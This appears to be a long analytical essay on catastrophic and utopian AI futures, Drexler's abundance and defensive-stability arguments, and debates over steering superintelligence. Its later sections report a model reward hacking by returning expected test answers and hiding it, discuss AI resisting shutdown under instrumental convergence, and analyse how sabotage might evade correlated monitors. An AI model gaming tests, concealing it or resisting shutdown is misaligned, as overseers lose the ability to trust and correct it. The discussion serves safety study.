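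Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People would notice what was happening and organise against it, perhaps well before the technology arrived, just as a rumour can start a run on a solvent bank. Past strikes and mutinies support him, but they worked because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers, and AI would remove those needs. Resistance would therefore have to come early. If he is right, people are more likely to fight than to slide quietly into powerlessness, but they might still lose.

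### Permanent tyranny

Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocracies depend on the public for taxes, labour and soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, they add, the need for educated citizens helped bring about democracy within two generations. A ruler with obedient AI workers, police and troops could do without the public. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scenario, mass surveillance also prevents any rebellion from starting.

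Many tyrannies have ended or softened when the tyrant died. Advanced medicine could prevent that death, and *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a single immortal dictator. Centuries of reflection might not improve him, because he could learn what is good and not care, or refuse to learn it in case it changed his mind.

A society could also be tyrannical without a tyrant. *Dystopia*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, repeats an example by the blogger Scott Alexander of a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

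### Suffering on a vast scale

Superintelligence could lead to enormous suffering in several ways. First, minds could suffer because they are useful, as farm animals do. Humans might not be useful to a superintelligence, but digital minds that do its work would be, and they could suffer this way if they can suffer at all. Second, Greenblatt mentions that someone might threaten to harm humans to extract something from a third party that cares about them, and he expects the results to be worse than death. Third, an ideology could cause the suffering. Kulveit and colleagues observe that ideologies that destroyed their own followers have tended to die out with them. If AI systems could spread an ideology by themselves, it could do far more harm to people and still survive.

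Greaves describes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value would match that from extinction. She considers the case unrealistic and suggests that requiring a catastrophe to be permanent might usefully exclude it. Excluding it helps researchers concentrate on more plausible dangers, but it would be strange for a comparison of outcomes to leave out one of the worst.

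### Which of these are worse than death

A future is worse than death for someone who, knowing what it would be like, would rather not live through it. Extinction isn't worse than death unless the dying is prolonged. Comfortable survival under AI rule isn't either, and for a person with a fatal illness it might be much better than life today. Absolute disempowerment may be worse than death for people who slowly starve.

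Mass suffering is almost by definition worse than death, but whether tyranny is worse depends on the regime. Most people who live under dictatorships want to go on living, so the loss of freedom alone rarely makes a life worse than none. A regime that tortured people could do so, especially if it kept them alive indefinitely and prevented suicide.

The earlier gamble, with its 90 percent chance of doubling the value of everyone's life, was worth 1.8 when failure meant death. If failure instead means a fate that a person values at −10, the gamble is worth

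0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8,

which is less than the 1 for declining, so the same person should now decline. Nobody knows how to set that −10.

The order of the outcomes also depends on who is judging. The comfortable zoo is far better than extinction for people alive now, but the two are nearly equal when measured by lost potential, because humanity loses almost all of the reachable universe in both. According to Greaves, people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think that early extinction would be bad.

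### Wealthy futures with something badly wrong

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with peace, scientific progress and a restored natural world. It also specifies that animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Without that condition, the humans could be just as happy while billions of digital servants were miserable, and they might never find out if the servants couldn't complain. That world would be neither a disaster for humanity nor a success.

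Bostrom has described a stranger failure in which people hand over more and more of their work, and eventually their place in the world, to digital minds. The resulting society is brilliant and complex, and every member says that life is worth living. But if digital minds are not conscious, nobody is there to enjoy it. The *Dystopia* entry classes this outcome as a dystopia that most of its inhabitants want.

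### A Paretotopia that is also an existential catastrophe

In one hypothetical future, AI systems gradually take charge of everything beyond the Solar System and leave the Solar System to humanity. Ten billion people live there in excellent health for as long as they wish, each with a hundred times today's average income. Human governments still run human affairs. The AIs keep the peace and fill the other galaxies with machinery that feels nothing.

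If you offered this future to people today, most would probably strongly prefer it to their present lives, and few would be worse off. That makes it a Paretotopia by Drexler's definition. But anyone who thinks that twice as many good lives are twice as good would count it as an existential catastrophe, because even an entire galaxy is only a four-billionth of what humanity could have reached, and the Solar System is a tiny part of a galaxy.

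Some people would refuse the offer because they don't want humanity to live by another power's permission, however kind. If enough of them felt strongly about it, this future would not be a Paretotopia. The conflict can also arise without AI rule. According to the *Dystopia* entry, a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness, might count it as a dystopia if everyone had the life of today's most privileged people forever, because so much more happiness was possible.

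Defenders of the broad definition can say that the galaxies would be a real loss. As far as anyone knows, no one else has claimed them, and the essay on disempowerment argues that humanity could keep far more of them by waiting, perhaps for a thousand years, before building a rival. A term that covers all such losses reminds people that a decision made this decade could settle what happens for billions of years.

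To most people, though, a catastrophe makes life worse than it is now. It seems perverse to use the same word for failing to get another galaxy, which nobody has ever owned, and for the violent death of every child on Earth. The word "existential" adds to the problem because it suggests a threat to existence. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes calling the other losses "stagnation risks". Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but replies that humanity's flourishing future could be what ceases to exist.

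The objection is a sound criticism of the word, but it doesn't refute the idea. Whether losing the galaxies is nearly as bad as extinction depends on whether value keeps growing with resources, not on what the loss is called. But if a speaker includes comfortable survival in a probability of "existential catastrophe", the audience may hear a forecast of their own deaths. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean.

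### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also named the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. It is an event after which expected value is much higher than before, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Their best historical candidate for a eucatastrophe is the origin of life on Earth. In the earlier example of the totalitarian regime, an escape would be a eucatastrophe because it would raise expected value from 1 back to 100.

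Greaves shows that reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often the same thing. Suppose superintelligence will lead to a future worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances. The expected value is 50, so success would double it and failure would reduce it to 0. Anything that makes success more likely reduces existential risk and increases existential hope by the same amount. If success is already 95 percent likely, the expected value is 95 and success adds only 5 points. Failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would no longer be a eucatastrophe, because people already expected it.

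A Paretotopia is a state of the world, whereas a eucatastrophe is an event and existential hope is a probability. A future is a Paretotopia if almost everyone is better off than they are today, while a eucatastrophe requires only a large rise in expected value, whoever benefits. A generation that accepted lasting poverty to make its descendants safe could bring about a eucatastrophe in which every living person was worse off. In the Solar System example, almost everyone alive gains. But if humanity had been likely to settle the galaxies itself, anyone who values those galaxies in proportion to their number would not consider the handover to the AIs a eucatastrophe.

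## Would abundance remove the reasons for conflict?

Several of the catastrophes above could begin with governments or companies fighting over who controls superintelligence. Drexler thinks that the wealth it could create gives them a reason not to fight. His argument, as he gives it in his 2018 talk and in AI Prospects, has six steps:

1. Competition for limited resources is a major cause of conflict. When the total is fixed, whatever one side gains, the other loses.
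2. Advanced AI could multiply the total enormously, perhaps a thousandfold, within the period that leaders plan for.
3. The more a party already has, the less it values each further unit.
4. After a large enough expansion, the difference between a fair share and nearly everything is therefore small compared with the gain that either would bring.
5. Anyone who tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance and may lose the gain altogether.
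6. Each side therefore does best by aiming for a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

Even if a thousandfold expansion is feasible, whether it would remove the reasons for conflict depends on what the rivals want and on what happens when an attempt to seize more fails.

### Two actors and a growing total

Two actors, A and B, start with 0.5 each. In one case the total rises from 1 to 1.5, and in the other it rises to 1,000. To measure A's gain, take the natural logarithm of its final holding divided by the 0.5 it started with. With half of a total of 1.5, A holds 0.75, so its gain is

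ln(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.41.

| A's share | Holding if the total is 1.5 | Gain | Holding if the total is 1,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.41 | 500 | +6.91 |
| 90% | 1.35 | +0.99 | 900 | +7.50 |
| 10% | 0.15 | −1.20 | 100 | +5.30 |

If A takes 90 percent of the smaller total, B loses more than two-thirds of what it had, but if A takes the same share of the larger total, B still ends up 200 times as rich as before.

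Under logarithmic utility, moving from 50 to 90 percent adds 0.59 for A in both cases, because the total cancels out of the calculation. The reward for greed therefore doesn't shrink, except relative to what A would gain by sharing equally. It is more than that gain in the first case and less than a tenth of it in the second.

The comparison matters once A could fail. If a failed grab leaves A where it started, with a gain of zero, A should try only if its chance of success is above

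0.41 / 0.99 = 41 percent

in the first case, and above

6.91 / 7.50 = 92 percent

in the second. This is Drexler's argument in numbers. A has so much to lose in the second case that it should grab only if it is almost certain to win.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the loser. Suppose instead that the loser of the struggle still gets 10 percent of the expanded total. A then needs a 73 percent chance of success, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Abundance therefore makes A more cautious only if a fight would destroy the new wealth or shut the loser out of it. That is plausible for a war between nuclear powers, but less so for a company that outmanoeuvres its competitors without damaging anything.

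Abundance also weakens the resistance that A should expect. When the total is 1.5, B would rather fight than accept a 10 percent share, because returning to the starting point would be better. When the total is 1,000, accepting 10 percent gives B a gain of 5.30. If resistance would either win B an equal share or return both sides to the start, B should resist only if its chance of winning the equal share is above 77 percent. A might therefore count on B to give in, but B could still refuse out of pride, or because a rival with nine times its resources might later take the rest.

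Drexler concedes that a logarithm exaggerates how much people care about doubling a windfall, so the model may understate his case. Suppose A's gain instead levels off, equaling 1 minus 0.5 divided by A's holding, so that it never exceeds 1. Moving from 50 to 90 percent of the total then adds 0.30 to A's gain when the total is 1.5, but only 0.0004 when it is 1,000. In the larger case, A needs a chance of success above 99.9 percent. Drexler mentions two reasons to expect something like this. Some desires can be satisfied completely, and information can be copied, so one side's use of it takes nothing from the other. But his conclusion then depends on how easily the people in charge can be satisfied, which can't be determined mathematically.

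### Desires that abundance doesn't satisfy

#### More without limit

Some people have linear preferences. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people will value the last galaxy as much as the first. If A has such preferences, the chance of success it needs in the thousandfold case falls to

(500 − 0.5) / (900 − 0.5) = about 56 percent.

In the smaller expansion the figure is 29 percent, so abundance still makes A more cautious, but far less than it would under logarithmic utility. People with such aims may be rare, and some could trade with people who want different things, but one of them in charge of a leading AI project would still be dangerous.

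#### Status

Status is relative, so the size of the total doesn't affect it. Suppose A gives equal weight to its own wealth and to its lead over B, measured by the logarithm of the ratio between their holdings. An equal split gives A no lead, while a 90 percent share gives it a lead worth 2.20. In the thousandfold case, A then needs a 71 percent chance of success to justify a grab, instead of 92 percent. In the smaller expansion, it needs only 13 percent. If A cares only about its lead, an equal share is worth nothing to it, and any chance of winning justifies a grab.

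Drexler claims only that abundance eases competition for rank "to some degree", since people can keep their rank as everyone grows richer, but rivals can't all be first.

#### Power and territory

Ordinary people may want less power over others than the ruler in the earlier example does. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than accept a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. But people who rise to the top of governments and companies may want power more than most.

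*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler 2025) describes a simplified game in which two powers get 95 each if they cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. Gambling on domination is therefore the better choice only if the chance of success is above 97.5 percent. Drexler admits that the small difference between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of recovering sacred national soil. If these added 50 to the winner's payoff, the required chance would fall to 78 percent. He also jokes that both sides can enjoy thwarting the other's supposed plans for world domination. Leaders could use this to present a settlement as a victory at home.

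Even with abundance, nobody could make more sacred land. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that this alone makes compromise impossible, because disputes between states usually involve many issues and one side can compensate the other with something else. Abundance would give states more to offer. Yet some rulers may want things that no payment could replace. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he saw no way of accommodating him.

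Hitler wanted land partly as a resource, so Drexler could argue that abundance would have weakened his motive for seizing it. But Drexler accepts that old rivalries over resources have grown into religious and ethnic grievances that would persist even if competition for resources ended.

### One large step

The argument requires decision-makers to see the expansion as a single step. At 3.5 percent annual growth, which Drexler takes as typical of the world economy, the total would grow by half in about 12 years and a thousandfold in about 200, which is further ahead than any government plans. If leaders instead see the same growth as about 17 successive increases of 50 percent, then at each one, a leader who ignores the later increases needs only a 41 percent chance of success to justify a grab.

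Drexler doesn't expect governments to see the expansion as one step until AI progress forces them to. Rival governments would then have to reach this view at about the same time. If government A expects a thousandfold expansion and government B expects one of 50 percent, B will be much more willing to fight, and A may arm itself because it knows this. An analysis published by OpenAI, based on interviews with senior national security leaders, found uncertainty about AI so deep that people could hold incompatible views of future security.

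### Why rich rivals may still go to war

A state can want nothing from its neighbour and still fear it. When it builds weapons to protect itself, the neighbour may feel threatened and do the same, which leaves both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Drexler agrees that his argument from abundance doesn't solve it, writing in AI Prospects that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

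Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. A good explanation of war must show what prevents them from reaching it. He considered two explanations convincing.

#### Hidden strength

States know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to mislead those rivals. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies, but it couldn't simply share what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement, and describing Japan's plans convincingly would have made those plans easier to defeat. Russia therefore refused to compromise.

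A rival's AI may be harder to assess than its army. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that satellites can help a country estimate a rival data centre's capacity but can't show which algorithms are running inside. The uncertainty will grow if developers keep their best models for internal use.

#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second explanation applies even when both sides have full information. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

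Powell applies similar reasoning to a state that is losing ground to a rival. Suppose that two states now have equal chances of winning a war, but that one of them will soon have a 90 percent chance. War destroys 20 percent of whatever they are dividing. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40

of the total. If it waits, the rising state can later expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war and won't accept less in a settlement. That leaves at most 0.28 for the declining state, which therefore prefers to attack now. The rising state would gladly promise it 0.45 forever to avoid the war, but would have every reason to break the promise once it was strong.

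In general, when both states are patient, the declining state attacks if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. Here Δ is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recalls that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war. Fearon's analysis adds that uneven growth isn't enough by itself, because the rising state could buy peace if it could bind itself to keep paying.

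Making the total a thousand times larger doesn't change the comparison if the winner of a war would inherit the larger total, because 0.40 and 0.28 grow by the same factor. Abundance helps only if it depends on peace. If war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the formula. But the formula assigns defeat a value of zero, and a government that considers subjugation worse than nothing might attack even when war would destroy more than half.

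Superintelligence could produce a much larger shift than a 40-point change in the odds. The LessWrong essay gives a better than even chance that a country which develops it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that nobody else could constrain it. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking a treaty. They might welcome a guaranteed share of its wealth, but they wouldn't want to depend on its goodwill.

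*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) identifies two problems with promises not to exploit an advantage in superintelligence. The gains from exploiting it could outweigh the consequences of breaking almost any commitment, and even a sincerely peaceful government may change once it can have whatever it wants. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), it is also doubtful that any realistic commitment could change states' incentives when they believe their survival is at stake.

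The LessWrong essay suggests a less familiar kind of commitment, in which the superintelligence would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would need to verify this and trust that the country couldn't retrain the system later.

### Structured transparency

Drexler wants rivals to use AI to check on one another. To keep this from exposing their secrets, he proposes structured transparency, which means deciding in detail who can learn what from a monitoring system. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) lists ways to do this. A system can limit the number and kinds of questions inspectors ask, delay their access until the information is no longer useful in battle, and remove identifying details. An AI system can search sensitive data inside a secure environment and report only the agreed signs of a threat. Some requests could require permission from several parties.

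The United States and the Soviet Union used simpler versions while remaining enemies. They agreed to let each other fly surveillance aircraft over military sites, with limits on the cameras and the number of flights. They also allowed inspections of missile sites and factories, and left their missile silos open to satellite observation.

Two AI powers might agree not to train models above a certain size without warning each other first. Each could install a monitor in the other's data centres that examined activity and reported once a week only whether the host had kept the agreement. This would keep the host's algorithms secret. But the host would have to trust that the monitor sent nothing else, and the inspector would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. The monitor also couldn't detect training in a hidden data centre.

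Drexler says complexity, reliability and trust are unsolved problems that grow with the size of the system. He thinks rivals can start with imperfect equipment and use it to build confidence in better equipment. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches on LessWrong, expresses hope for a related idea, in which secure AI systems act as intermediaries that can see both sides' secrets without disclosing them.

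Transparency helps more with hidden strength than with unenforceable promises. It can show that a rival has kept an agreement so far, but not that the rival will keep it after becoming much stronger. The LessWrong essay on war also warns that a country could become more frightened when it learns how far ahead its rival is. Inspection is therefore most useful when it gives the other side enough time to respond.

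### Defensive stability

A state that can reliably protect itself doesn't have to rely on its rival's promises. Drexler uses the term "defensive stability" for the condition in which each side can defend itself without threatening the others. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and mildest when defence has the advantage and everyone can tell the difference.

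Attack is often cheaper than defence, but Drexler argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) that rivals could make up for this by agreeing to build far more defensive systems than offensive ones. If a missile costs 1 unit and stopping it costs 10, a country must spend 1,000 to defend itself against 100 missiles. A vastly richer world could afford that, as long as inspectors could confirm that there were only 100 missiles. Abundance might then do more for peace by making defences affordable than by making rivals less greedy.

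Reliable defence would also fix a weakness in Drexler's game. As he presents it, each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. If its rival seeks only defence, a power gets 100 for seeking domination and 95 for cooperating. If its rival seeks domination, a power that seeks only defence gets −100, while one that also seeks domination at least has a chance of winning. Drexler writes that informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but confidence that a rival will hold back also makes it tempting to attack.

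Suppose that defences defeat one attempt at domination in ten, and that the failed attacker gets −100. An attempt is then worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80,

which is less than 95. Each side now prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. Both might still race out of fear, but Fearon thinks that a small number of states should be able to solve this kind of problem by communicating. By these numbers, even weak defences would remove the temptation to attack, though much stronger ones would be needed to make anyone feel safe.

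It isn't clear that defence can work in every field at once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defenders have to obey the law and attackers don't, and that an attacker may need to win in only one area. Drexler replies with what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI systems that monitored gene synthesis everywhere could prevent anyone from making the pathogen. But getting those systems into position is most of the problem. Drexler acknowledges that such power to intervene suggests dystopia, and says that governing it would require advanced AI.

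### Could verification and defence be ready in time?

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) expects provably secure software to be the first of the necessary abilities to arrive, because AI is already good at programming and proving theorems. Structured transparency follows, since it needs software that people can trust. Enormous productive capacity and the ability to design and deploy new systems quickly come next. Large-scale, verifiable defence comes last because it depends on all the others.

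This order is a problem for his plan. Factories that can produce huge numbers of defensive systems could also produce weapons, so a leading power may be able to arm itself very quickly before anyone has adequate defences. Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, sees a similar gap in computer security. In *The End-State Fallacy*, he accepts that AI may eventually find and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, but argues that it is currently strengthening attackers faster than defenders. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, notes that he says little about which effects of AI will come first or how a world with such capabilities could go badly wrong.

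Drexler's answer is a "late pivot". Governments could keep competing for now while they prepare plans for defence and verification, which they would adopt when the dangers become too obvious to ignore. Weapons makers would then switch to defensive systems, using what they had learned from the competition. He thinks the change might take years rather than decades, and that AI could shorten it to months.

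A late pivot could easily be too late to prevent an attack. In Powell's model, the declining state attacks before power shifts, while it still has a good chance of winning. The defences therefore have to be credible by the time a rival expects to lose, which may be well before anyone has superintelligence. Drexler also writes that if one power became confident of winning, its adversary might strike first. One option would be a nuclear explosion high above the coast, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres without directly killing anyone. A government might gamble that the other side would respond only in kind.

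Some verification could probably be ready in time, because it comes early in Drexler's sequence and rivals have accepted inspections before, but large-scale defence probably couldn't be if the leading power advances as fast as it can. Early verification may therefore be most useful for keeping power from shifting too quickly while defences are built. Powell's discussion of a model by Fearon gives this approach some support. In the model, each concession makes a rival slightly stronger, yet the two sides never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power. War becomes possible when a concession causes a sudden jump in power.

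That creates a tension in Drexler's case. His argument about greed works best when leaders expect one enormous leap in wealth, but peace is safest when power changes in small steps. Leaders could reconcile the two by committing to the final outcome first and then approaching it gradually, and Drexler does say that realistic paths must be incremental. But they would have to keep that outcome in mind throughout, because a government that began to bargain over each step separately would again be weighing 50 percent gains, where a grab looks much more attractive.

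### What to aim for if defence comes too late

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn address many of the same problems without assuming that defence will succeed. They describe features of a good transition that should appeal to people with very different values. One is continuity, which fits well with Drexler's approach. It means avoiding needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power, and keeping institutions stable enough for people to rely on agreements.

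They also see an advantage in acting before anyone knows who will win. Suppose that A and B each have an even chance of getting 90 percent of a total of 1,000, with 10 percent going to the other. Under logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth

0.5 × 7.50 + 0.5 × 5.30 = 6.40

to each of them, compared with 6.91 for an equal split. Both should therefore agree now to share equally. Once A knows that it is ahead, it no longer benefits from the agreement, so the two need a way to enforce it before then.

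Bostrom and colleagues differ most from Drexler on what should happen if coordination fails. They want someone to be able to stabilise the world to prevent a catastrophe. This might require intensive global surveillance, the suppression of dangerous technology, or a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. They also mention favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage for use in an emergency. Drexler wants the great powers to remain autonomous. The emergency option might save a world in which defence had failed, but a rival that saw one country acquiring it would have a strong reason to attack first.

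The two approaches also differ over negotiation. Drexler hopes that AI will help rivals find agreements too complicated for people to work out on their own. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a sufficiently persuasive AI might get people to accept almost any deal, so their consent would no longer show that the deal was good for them. They suggest that consent might count only if each party had its own capable AI adviser.

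They call their most modest aim "epsilon-magnanimity", the willingness to spend a tiny fraction of one's resources on things that others value and to which there is little objection except cost. If A controlled the whole total of 1,000 and gave B one-tenth of one percent, B would hold 1, twice what it started with. Under logarithmic utility, the gift would lower A's utility by only 0.001. They argue that in a world this wealthy, whether the powerful are completely selfish matters more than how generous they are. B would be richer but would depend entirely on A's continued generosity, and a government might go to war to avoid that.

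## Can superintelligent AI be steered, and what odds do experts give?

Drexler's plan for peace, from the monitors in data centres to the mass production of defences, relies on very capable AI that does what people ask. If nobody can steer such systems, an agreement between rivals to share the wealth is worth very little. Drexler thinks people can steer them, and that the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind with its own plans makes steering look harder than it is.

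### Intelligence as a resource

In a 2018 talk, Drexler used translation software as an example. Better software would draw on more knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, and might eventually draw on more than any person has, but it would still only translate. Drexler expects superintelligence to consist of many such services, including the development of new ones. Some services, such as driving a car, require planning and action. He is willing to call those agents, but he sees them as products with limited jobs.

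For large projects, Drexler proposes an "open agency", in which different AI systems propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and check the results, while people make the choices. Human organisations already work this way. In AI Prospects, he notes that they have reached the Moon even though no single person understood the whole project. He divides the work by role rather than by ability, so any role could go to the most capable model available.

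He thinks this arrangement would suit tasks such as drug development. Suppose a health ministry wants a cure for drug-resistant tuberculosis within five years, for $2 billion.

1. Officials give the goal, deadline and budget to planning models from several developers. Each model produces a few plans, most of which the officials will throw away.
2. Other models look for faults. One finds that a plan depends on a chemical that only one factory makes. Another, which predicts what people will object to, warns about a trial that would recruit prisoners.
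3. The officials compare the surviving plans with the help of AI advisers, ask for changes and choose one.
4. Specialised systems carry out limited tasks. One has until March, and a fixed amount of computing time, to design 500 candidate molecules.
5. Separate monitors compare the results with the plan. When a candidate damages the livers of test animals, the officials send the problem back to the planners.

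If the officials cancel the project, they don't have to overcome an AI determined to finish it. The planners have already done their work, and the other systems had only temporary assignments. A system that tried to sabotage the drug would also have to get past critics and monitors whose job is to find faults.

The protection depends on how independent those monitors are. Suppose each of three monitors misses one act of sabotage in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only one in a thousand. But if one act in twenty exploits a blind spot that all three share, at least 50 in a thousand get through. Drexler therefore wants the systems to have diverse training, opposed roles and limited communication. The officials are another weak point, because they may approve whatever their advisers recommend if they can't follow the plan.

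### Are open-ended goals a design choice?

Many arguments about dangerous AI appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help achieve almost any goal. In AI Prospects, Drexler accepts that this is often correct for a system that persistently pursues an unbounded goal, but he denies that a highly capable system has to have such a goal.

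People expect AI to put self-preservation first, he argues, because every intelligence they know came from evolution. Animals that failed to protect themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation came before everything else. Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks and don't measure a model's survival. A model can therefore reason very well about self-preservation without organising its behaviour around it. Developers can also stop a model from learning after training, which keeps it stable.

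The wording of the task matters too. An AI system told to maximise a company's profits could always benefit from more power. One told to cut this week's delivery costs by 5 percent using the existing trucks would exceed its budget if it tried to take over a power station. Drexler points out that doing a bounded task well usually means using fewer resources.

He doesn't claim that this removes every danger. AI systems may still exploit badly written instructions or deceive the people who train them, but he regards these as problems for engineers and governments to solve rather than inevitable results of high ability. He also said in 2018 that an AI system could cause "nasty scenarios" if someone trained it to maximise money and released it on the internet without checks.

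### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't control what goals a system ends up with. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their book, describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming problems. Sometimes it returned the answers that the tests expected instead of writing a program to work them out, and users reported that it hid some of the cheating. Neither the users nor Anthropic wanted this, but training rewards a model that cheats without getting caught as much as one that solves the problem.

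Another page of the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, gives the hypothetical example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to prefer approving looks, bright colours, or a mixture of things. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn during training, so no one could tell from the barn which the AI has. If the AI became much more intelligent and had other ways to get what it preferred, which preferences it had could matter enormously.

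MIRI's *The Problem* compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was reliably nutritious until people invented junk food.

MIRI also argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, yet if an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. An AI that could complete a long engineering project would need similar persistence when suppliers failed or designs didn't work, and it would treat an engineer's attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

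Drexler could reply that only the organisation has to persist, not each of its parts. A year's work might consist of a thousand short assignments, with people revising the plan between them. Soares doubts this is possible. In a 2022 post, he argued that the separate services would either lack the core of intelligence or include one with enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expected undivided systems to become overwhelmingly powerful before people could use the divided ones to make the world safe. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals he discussed.

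The disagreement is partly about which kinds of work people can divide into separate tasks. Designing molecules to a specification is fairly easy to separate from other work, but discovering how a disease works might require one system to choose its own experiments for months and change its aims as it learns. Nobody knows how much of the most important work is of the second kind.

MIRI is so pessimistic because developers may have only one chance. They usually improve AI by letting it fail and correcting it, which won't work if the first serious failure kills them. Even so, in his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, let alone that it would be with 100 years and unlimited retries.

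#### How bad would the wrong goals be?

An AI could have goals nobody chose without threatening humanity. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* objects that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Breeders know what they want and have produced fairly reliable guide dogs, but they have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

Joseph Carlsmith makes a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. If an AI ran the world according to its own values, even a small flaw in them could be disastrous. Carlsmith instead wants AI that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error. Such a system could have very strange preferences as long as it reliably rejected opportunities to go rogue. This weakens the argument from the barn, because developers would no longer have to get every preference right.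 But the AI would still have to reject those opportunities in situations unlike any in training, including ones where it could get away with disobeying.

### Will people choose the safer design?

Companies may build autonomous agents even if Drexler's arrangement would work, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "it makes business sense". They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google were promoting agents too.

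*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives a practical reason for the demand. Users often can't list every step of a task in advance, especially when they don't know what will go wrong. It helps to give the AI a final goal and let it work out the rest, but that freedom also makes the AI riskier. *AI optimization, not options or optimism*, a reply to Drexler, similarly argues that the more general an AI becomes, the more likely it is that people will have to think of it as an agent.

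Human approval also takes time. If each of a project's 200 decisions waits a day for an official, the delays add up to more than six months. A competitor that let its AI agents decide would finish sooner. Drexler thinks decision-makers won't want to give up their power, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to compare options. He is probably right about building a factory, where people could approve a few large decisions and leave the small ones to AI. It is harder to see how this would work in a cyberattack that lasts minutes.

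In his guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt says Drexler writes little about situations where people would want agents. He also asks what happens if the largest models become so expensive that only a few companies can compete. That would be a problem for Drexler's design, which relies on rival planners and critics, because they might all come from the same developer and share its mistakes. Cotton-Barratt would also like someone to work out when misalignment would still be a worry with Drexler's safeguards in place.

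Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler as showing people what they could build, without quite predicting or prescribing it. On that reading, the popularity of autonomous agents doesn't refute Drexler. But Drexler's plan for peace depends on powerful organisations choosing the option he describes, and they have commercial and military reasons not to.

According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous agent, if only for amusement. He hopes that enough superintelligent services will exist by then to protect everyone else. The order of events is therefore crucial, as it was for defensive weapons, and Drexler and Soares disagree about it.

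### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

AI agents have become much better at working alone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, as of April 20, the longest METR software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability took humans 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

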